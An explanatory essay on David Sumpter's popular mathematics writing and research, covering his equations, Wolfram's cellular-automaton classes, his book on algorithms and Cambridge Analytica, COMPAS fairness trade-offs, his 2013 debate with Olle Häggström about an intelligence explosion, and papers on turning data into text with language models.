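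Rounding up makes the sum easy to do in one's head, but it can also stop the rule from working. If a series scores eight once and seven ever afterwards, *Q* is always (8 + 7)/2, or 7.5, which rounds back up to eight. The viewer never stops watching, even though every episode after the first gets a score that the rule is meant to reject.

Sumpter returns to ants with this equation, because a pheromone trail also keeps a running score of how good a food source has been. With positive feedback added to the equation, colonies run the familiar risk of getting stuck, but ants that respond too weakly to a trail spread out at random. Sumpter compares the flexible state in between to a collective fear of missing out, which people know from social media and find exhausting. He advises them to rest, as ants also do.

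The confidence equation puts a margin of error around an average. In his column for Uppsala University Magazine, Sumpter uses the invented example of Jess, who has a horrible boss but works for a human rights organisation. She rates each day from zero to five stars, and after a few months her average is 2.1 ± 0.1 stars.

That margin looks too small. If her ratings typically vary by about one star from day to day, a standard 95% interval of ±0.1 needs about 380 working days, and after 80 days the margin would be about ±0.2. It is still clear that most of her days are poor, but she can't use a margin of error to decide how many poor days to accept for a worthwhile cause.

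Gamblers can use the same equation to test whether a winning strategy is real. Someone with a true advantage of 3% on even-money bets would typically need over 4,000 bets before a 95% confidence interval for the advantage excluded zero, so an edge as small as the one in *Soccermatics* takes many bets to confirm.

Tony Mann (2020), in his review *The Ten Equations that Rule the World*, praised the book's clarity and Sumpter's willingness to question the morality of his own work. Mann, who directs the Greenwich Maths Centre, singled out the point that gambling profits ultimately come from small, ill-informed punters rather than wealthy bookmakers. He mainly objected that the confidence, learning and universal equations are not equations, because they do not set one thing equal to another; the universal equation, for example, is just "If … then". He also doubted that Sumpter was consistent in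 telling the book's running story about a secret society of people who know the equations.

The complaint about terminology is fair, but it doesn't undermine Sumpter's practical claim. The quality of the numbers people put in is a more serious problem. Sumpter partly addresses this at the end of the Oxford lecture, where he rejects the idea of a secret number behind everything. The golden ratio, about 1.618, appears in a certain rectangle and in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number is the sum of the previous two. He shows that both problems reduce to the equation *x*² = *x* + 1, so they share a solution. In his view, mathematics without data can only restate itself, and it becomes useful when people combine it with observations.

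In 2022 Sumpter won the Disa Prize for his popular books. According to Uppsala University's *The Disa Prize*, the university and a local student bookshop founded the award, worth 50,000 kronor, to promote popular science writing. The winner should preferably have a connection with Uppsala.

### Four ways of thinking

*Four Ways of Thinking* (2023) starts from an article that the physicist Stephen Wolfram wrote in 1984, at 24. Wolfram was studying cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update at once by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

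*Cellular automata*, from the book's companion website, includes code for several of them. Under the domino rule, a cell becomes 1 if the cell on its left is 1, and otherwise stays as it is. A single 1 therefore spreads until it fills the row, which then stops changing. Under another rule, every cell switches at each step, so the row alternates between two patterns forever.

These are examples of Wolfram's first two classes, stable and periodic. In the third class, chaotic, the pattern looks random and a small change at the start can spread widely. The fourth class, complex, produces structures that persist, move and interact. *Patterns*, an extract from the book, describes Wolfram's hypothesis that every physical, biological or social process belongs to one of these classes. Sumpter's everyday examples are a sleeping dog for stability, daily routines for periodicity, a coin toss for chaos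 and family relationships for complexity.

Which class something belongs to often depends on what someone wants to know about it. Sumpter gives boiling pasta water as an example of chaos, because its molecules move at random. For the cook, the same water is stable at about 100 degrees. The classes are therefore more useful for choosing how to describe something than for sorting the world into four kinds.

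Similar ideas were taught at the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems. Gardiner reports in *The Santa Fe Institute's Complex Systems Summer School* that one lecturer at the school in June 1997 argued that modelling individual grains of sand makes no sense when studying dunes that stretch for kilometres. Sumpter sets scenes of the book in Santa Fe, where a character called Chris presents the rules, and Sumpter and a character called Esther look for more. In 1997 Sumpter was probably a doctoral student working on closely related problems, so the summer school is a likely source for these scenes. Gardiner, one of 84 participants that year, does not mention him, so the date of Sumpter's visit remains uncertain.

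Sumpter turns the four classes into statistical, interactive, chaotic and complex thinking. According to the summary of his 2023 Oxford lecture, *Four Ways of Thinking*, statistical thinking can help a football club sign players, interactive thinking can help couples bicker less, chaotic thinking is about learning to let go, and complex thinking can help a team organise an attack.

Sumpter's ways of thinking match Wolfram's classes only loosely. The companion website (2023) lists the domino rule under interactive thinking, although the rule produces a stable pattern. Interaction can easily produce stable patterns, and Sumpter is describing how a person might reason about a system rather than how the system behaves, which is what Wolfram's classes describe.

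Sumpter uses grit, the psychologist Angela Duckworth's name for passion and perseverance towards long-term goals, to show the limits of statistical thinking. In Duckworth's early studies, differences in grit accounted for about 4% of the variation in success, a correlation of 0.2. If grit and success both follow a bell curve, the grittier of two people has about a 56% chance of being the more successful. An organisation that selects thousands of people may find this useful, but it is very little help in predicting how any one of them will do.

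In the 2020 lecture, Sumpter had similarly checked the effect of screens on teenagers' wellbeing. A graph that seemed to show a sharp fall covered only part of the wellbeing scale, and the effect was about 1%. In the same research, the effect of missing breakfast or a good night's sleep was 3%, so he spends three times as long talking to his children about sleep and breakfast as nagging them about their phones.

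Sumpter takes his measure of complexity from the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who defined the complexity of a pattern as the length of the shortest description that can produce it. A row of 70 alternating 0s and 1s can be described as "write 01 thirty-five times". The results of 70 coin tosses usually have no description shorter than the full list.

Kolmogorov's measure does not identify Wolfram's complex class. Coin tosses score highest, although most people would not call them complex. A chaotic automaton can score low, because a short rule and a starting row can reproduce a pattern that looks random. The measure does reflect the aim of much of Sumpter's research, which is to find a short rule behind a complicated pattern, as he tried to do with shoals and swarms.

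The companion website illustrates this by accident. Its page on complex automata, *I, II, III, IV*, includes an image labelled Rule 110, a famous example of the complex class. But the code below the image uses the outputs 10110010, which is rule 178, and prints 70 rows of 70 digits that form a growing chequerboard. The site gives the same rule earlier, under interactive thinking. Changing the eight digits to 01101110 gives rule 110. The two descriptions are equally short, but rule 110 produces structures that are much harder to follow than the chequerboard, which anybody can predict.

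Penguin's page of reviews for *Four Ways of Thinking* is warm, though the publisher chose the quotes. James McConnachie of *The Sunday Times*, who hated mathematics at school, wished that Sumpter had been his teacher, and Steven Poole of *The Guardian* found the book "eccentrically fascinating". It appears to be Sumpter's latest book. The newest release under his name is its American paperback, which the German bookseller genialokal dates to 6 October 2026.

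## Writing about algorithms and artificial intelligence

While researching *Outnumbered* (2018), his book about algorithms, Sumpter visited Google and came away afraid of the future that mathematicians and computer scientists were creating. He writes in *How I stopped worrying and learned to love algorithms*, an extract from the book, that a year of examining the evidence calmed him down. He also describes a party where guests told him that Facebook could control people's emotions, that a company with everyone's profile had probably won Donald Trump the presidency, and that computers might one day turn people into paper clips. Sumpter corrected them point by point, then hated himself for it because they had genuine worries about how society was changing.

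In *Outnumbered*, Sumpter wrote about Cambridge Analytica, a company that built profiles of voters. *Shadowy puppet masters or snake oil salesmen?* (Sutton, 2018) reports that about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. The resulting database covered 50 million people, about 185 for each person who installed the quiz. The story broke in 2015 but did not get widespread coverage until March 2018. Sumpter's book came out on 19 April, according to the Portobello Bookshop, so he had interviewed Kogan and written about the company before most people had heard of it.

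Macmillan describes the book as an investigation of the equations that analyse us, influence us and "will (maybe) become like us", and the book covers these in three parts of seven, six and five chapters. Clegg (2018), in his review *Outnumbered*, reports that Sumpter often builds a model of an algorithm and uses it to show how feeble the real one is. Clegg thought the message important but the style dry, and found it hard to get excited about things that turn out not to be happening.

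### Friends, likes and voters

Bandoch (2021) describes one of these reconstructions in *Algorytmy kontra ludzie*, a review for Polish sociologists. Sumpter took 15 recent Facebook posts from each of 32 friends and sorted all 480 into 13 categories, such as family, politics and work, so that each friend became a row of 13 numbers. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of categories along which people differ most, then the next most important combination, and so on. If friends who post a lot about family tend to post little about politics, for example, one number can capture much of the information in both categories.

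The first combination seemed to separate public from private posters, and the second seemed to separate culture from the workplace. Nobody had programmed the algorithm to look for these differences, and most of the friends agreed with where it placed them. Their agreement is a fairly weak test, though, because Sumpter had chosen the categories and named the results, and people often accept a plausible description of themselves.

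In research on over 58,000 volunteers, a model based on Facebook likes distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. But Cambridge Analytica promised to work out voters' personalities and use them to change votes, which is much harder. By Sumpter's account, its approach would have meant Democrats encouraging Harry Potter fans to vote while Republicans targeted campers and Starbucks drinkers.

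Antonio García Martínez, whom Sutton quotes, pointed out that this uses one unreliable prediction to make another. Suppose a personality score based on likes has a correlation of 0.4 with a person's real personality, and personality has a correlation of 0.2 with their reaction to an advert. If the score and the reaction have no other connection, the correlation between them is only 0.08, and the score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in reactions.

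Sumpter concluded that the company had neither the tools nor the data to target personalities, and that it had nothing to do with Trump's success. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the evidence. A campaign can also win by getting its supporters to vote or discouraging its opponents' supporters from voting, and the psychologist Tom Stafford told Sutton that this was probably the place to look for an effect.

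### Bubbles and popularity

To test for filter bubbles, in which people see almost nothing they disagree with, Sumpter sorted his Twitter contacts by their attitude to Brexit and repeated the analysis for several hundred other users. Hardly any of them were in such a bubble, and even committed supporters of one side saw news from the other. In a 2018 Uppsala University interview, *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of a bacterium*, he cited American studies that put conspiracy groups living in their own bubbles at 1–5% of the population, which would be 2.5 to 12.5 million people among 250 million adults.

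Sumpter also thought that what people see has little effect on them. In a Facebook experiment on more than 100,000 users, some were shown fewer positive posts. Their own posts changed by about 0.1%, or roughly one extra negative word a month. In a study by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, about 15% of people remembered fake news stories that had circulated, but 14% "remembered" stories that the researchers had made up. Most of the memories reported by the 15% may therefore have been false.

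The fake news study measures what people remember, but a story can influence someone who later forgets where it came from. Bandoch cites other research in which false stories that supported a conspiracy theory became more credible to the theory's followers, who then spread them. He thinks the book's greatest flaw is that Sumpter cites almost only studies that agree with him and then supports his conclusion with anecdotes about his family and friends.

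Sumpter did find that lists of what other customers "also liked" had a strong effect. They produce the same positive feedback as the bees' dances, so which items become popular is close to random. According to Clegg, this helps to explain YouTube stars whose success nobody can understand. Sumpter also warned about websites that publish fake product reviews to earn commission on sales, which he considered more dangerous than fake news.

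Sumpter also did not think that algorithms were much better than people at predicting the future. He compared election forecasts by the statistical website FiveThirtyEight, a betting market and Carl Diggler, a fictional pundit whose two creators relied on their own knowledge and hunches. He used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Over three election years, the three forecasters did about equally well.

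### Impossibly unbiased

Mistaken predictions matter more when courts use them. COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists found that it wrongly identified black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants in the same risk group reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race.

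*Outnumbered* covers the dispute over whether COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, is biased. Both sides could be right, and the chapter title "Impossibly unbiased" fits the mathematical result behind the dispute. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and that 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. An algorithm catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. By those two measures it treats the groups equally, but it wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who won't reoffend and only 10% of those in the second.

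| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the algorithm flags | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless people it flags | 20 | 8 |
| All harmless people | 50 | 80 |
| Share of harmless people it flags | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, with two false flags for every three correct ones. But a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be falsely flagged, because that group has more reoffenders, and therefore more false flags, and fewer harmless people.

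Closing the gap creates another one. If the algorithm also wrongly flagged 40% of harmless people in the second group, it would flag 32 of them along with the 12 reoffenders, and only 27% of its flags would be correct. If it instead wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless people in the first group, or five people, it could catch only 7.5 reoffenders on average while keeping 60% of its flags correct. That is 15% of the reoffenders in the first group, compared with 60% in the second.

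*The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) credits Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, with showing that measures of fairness conflict, and extends the result to many other measures. The proofs use little more than Bayes' rule, which Sumpter later called the judgement equation. The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the algorithm never makes a mistake. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, however good the programming is.

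The result does not justify every gap between groups, because it takes the reoffending rates as given. Courts usually know only about the crimes that police detect. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be too high, and the algorithm may reproduce the error.

Sumpter found a similar problem in algorithms that process language. These algorithms represent each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that usually appear near it. To complete the comparison "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …", an algorithm takes the difference between the numbers for "man" and "computer programmer" and adds it to those for "woman". In the example he gave Uppsala University, the answer was "housewife".

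Sumpter blamed the prejudices in algorithms on the texts that people had written, but he was inconsistent about whether algorithms make prejudice worse. In the interview he said that they pick up people's prejudices and take them further. In the extract he wrote that they have not made sexism and racism worse. His answer in the interview is more convincing, because a program that repeats an old association in thousands of new decisions could well make prejudice worse.

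### Just below a bacterium

In the last part of the book, Sumpter looks for the living thing whose intelligence is closest to AI's. He rejects humans, dogs and bees, and settles on a bacterium. He told Uppsala University that algorithms were "just below" this level.

Sumpter argued that insects could learn from one another in a way that algorithms and robots could not. He cited British researchers who had rewarded a bumblebee with food for pushing a ball into a goal. A second bee that watched also managed to score. As evidence about bacteria, he said that *E. coli*, which lives in the gut, knows what food to look for.

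He also gave examples of AI getting things wrong, such as a neural network trained on Tolstoy that wrote grammatical but meaningless sentences about a face that expressed cigarettes. Another program had taught itself to play the board game Go at a champion's level, but Sumpter did not think this showed general intelligence. According to Bandoch, Sumpter thought fears about AI would become plausible only when a computer could generalise, draw conclusions and use them to solve new problems.

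The systems of 2018 did have the weakness described in the argument about bees, but the argument about bacteria is less convincing. *E. coli* finds food by swimming on while conditions improve and changing direction more often when they get worse, a rule that a few lines of code can follow. Unlike a program, a bacterium can keep itself alive and reproduce, which is impressive but not obviously intelligence. The comparison also puts every ability on one scale, although bacteria and programs do very different things, such as digesting sugar and playing Go.

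The comparison is wrong as a description of AI in late 2026. AI has written proofs of major open problems in mathematics, including VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture in November 2026. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These systems generalise and solve new problems, so they meet the condition Sumpter set for taking fears about AI seriously.

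In the same interview, Sumpter said he was "quite sceptical" that AI would take over the world, at least within the next century. This was a bolder forecast than he had been willing to make five years earlier.

### The argument about an intelligence explosion

In October 2013 the mathematician Olle Häggström invited Sumpter to write a post for Häggström's blog about the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could improve very rapidly until it was far more intelligent than people. Sumpter (2013) titled the post *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*.

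By "nonsense" he meant a claim that the available data cannot support, even if it later turns out to be true. He imagined someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot and predicts flying machines that can destroy cities. The prediction is right, but the neighbours are right to dismiss it, because one passing chariot is no evidence for flying machines. The chariot is much better evidence that somebody could build a four-wheeled wagon, and building one would advance science. Sumpter wrote that he did not know whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

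Häggström replied the next day in *No nonsense* (2013), arguing that a much harder achievement need not be much less likely. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts, so he put his chance of finishing the next one at 0.97, and his chance of completing the first 500 metres at 0.995. He also rejected the claim that there was no data, since computer hardware had improved exponentially and nature had produced intelligence at least once. He pointed out that climate scientists also make predictions about 2100 that nobody can test yet, by reasoning from things they can test.

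Sumpter replied in the comments that he had never called an intelligence explosion unlikely. He said the half marathon was a good example of a prediction based on data, because many people like Häggström had run one, but nobody had comparable data about an intelligence explosion or could say which technology would lead to it. Darwin spent five years sailing around the world and talked to farmers about breeding before he produced his theory, and Sumpter thought writers on the intelligence explosion had skipped this stage.

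A simple calculation supports both Häggström's point that an outcome that requires many steps can still be likely and Sumpter's point that, without data about the steps, its probability could be almost anything. If a distant technology requires ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all ten is about 35%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 0.1%.

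They disagreed mainly about what to do with such a wide range. Häggström thought the future of humanity might be at stake, which justified some research funding and more theory than scientists would usually accept. He pointed out that climate research received at least 1,000 times as much funding. Sumpter replied that 1,000 was a small number, because the probability of a model tends to fall exponentially as data become scarcer.

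Sumpter's standard works well for deciding what scientists know, but less well for deciding what to prepare for. If precautions against a disaster take 20 years and clear evidence comes only five years in advance, people who wait for the evidence will be 15 years late. His objection still applies to anyone who gives a precise probability, but Häggström did not give one and said he was agnostic about how likely the explosion was.

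### Putting models into words

By 2025 Sumpter was building tools with language models, neural networks trained to predict text. These models write fluently but often misinterpret numbers. In *Representing data in words* (2025), Caut, Rouillard and colleagues, with Sumpter as last author, introduced a method they call wordalisation. It turns data into prose, as visualisation turns data into charts, without having the language model do the arithmetic.

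In their example of Harry Kane, the program first calculates how many standard deviations he is from the average forward on each measure, then uses fixed thresholds to turn each score into a label. His score of 2.04 for goals is "outstanding" because it is above 1.5, while his −0.72 for assists is "below average". A template puts the labels into dull but accurate sentences, and the language model turns these into a short scouting report.

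The instructions to the model have four parts: who it is (a football scout based in the UK), what it knows, what data to use and how to answer. The part on what it knows consists of questions with an expert's answers, for example on why a forward with many goals may just have been lucky. The part on how to answer includes examples of good reports for the model to imitate. This method works partly because a language model can pick up a task from a few examples. Sumpter had argued in 2018 that algorithms could not learn from others as a bumblebee does.

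Even the paper's own example contains an error. Kane's score for key passes was −0.47, which counts as "average" under the thresholds, but the finished report describes it as below average.

Caut and colleagues measured such errors by having Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write texts in three ways and then check them for unsupported conclusions. It found them in 91% of texts written without data, 50% of those written from raw statistics and 18% of wordalisations. The same model wrote and checked the texts, which makes the apparently large improvement less certain.

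In 121 ratings from 26 people, wordalisations were rated no more faithful or useful than texts written from raw statistics. They were rated more engaging, but the evidence is weak: the *p*-value was 0.04, the researchers compared several qualities, and many ratings came from the same people. Giving the model any data at all produced the clearest benefit. The paper describes the current version as educational and unsuitable for professional uses such as recruitment.

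A second paper applied the method to a model's predictions. Rahimian, Flisar and Sumpter (2025), in *Automated Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Footballing Actions in Words*, set out to explain expected goals, the probability that a shot will score, to coaches. Sumpter gave the football company Twelve as one of his two affiliations. The team used logistic regression, which adds up the effects of things like distance, angle and nearby defenders:

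log-odds = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Here each *x* is a fact about the shot, each *β* is its weight, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of scoring to the chance of missing. To find what was unusual about a shot, the program subtracts the average of each *x* over all shots from its value for that shot, then multiplies the difference by *β* to get that fact's contribution. It reports only contributions above 0.1 or below −0.1. For a shot with a 10% chance of scoring, a contribution of 0.1 raises the chance to about 10.9%, so this rule leaves out only small effects.

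The choice of words is harder to get right. A shot by Florian Wirtz with a 14% chance of scoring counts as "high-quality" because it was better than at least three-quarters of shots in the data, although players miss six out of seven such chances. The template text for this shot also contains a mistake that did not come from a language model. According to the text, the number of opponents in front of goal increased the chance of scoring "because the shot was heavily contested". The model that estimated the chance may well have been right to count this as a positive, if there were fewer opponents than usual, but the explanation makes no sense. A coach would notice this at once, but an automated check that tests only whether the effect was positive or negative would mark it correct.

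Rahimian and colleagues relied on checks of this kind, using Gemini to check whether each text correctly presented the effects of distance to goal and distance from the centre of the pitch, and separately to rate how engaging it was. A plain list of every contribution was the most accurate but scored low for engagement. The full wordalisation was the most engaging and came second for accuracy. Coaches had not yet judged whether the texts were correct or useful, and the researchers planned to ask them next.

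In wordalisation, people choose the statistical model and set the rules for interpreting it before a language model writes anything. Sumpter's 2026 courses are about AI agents, which can also write and run the statistical code, so researchers who use them have to check the analysis as well as the prose.
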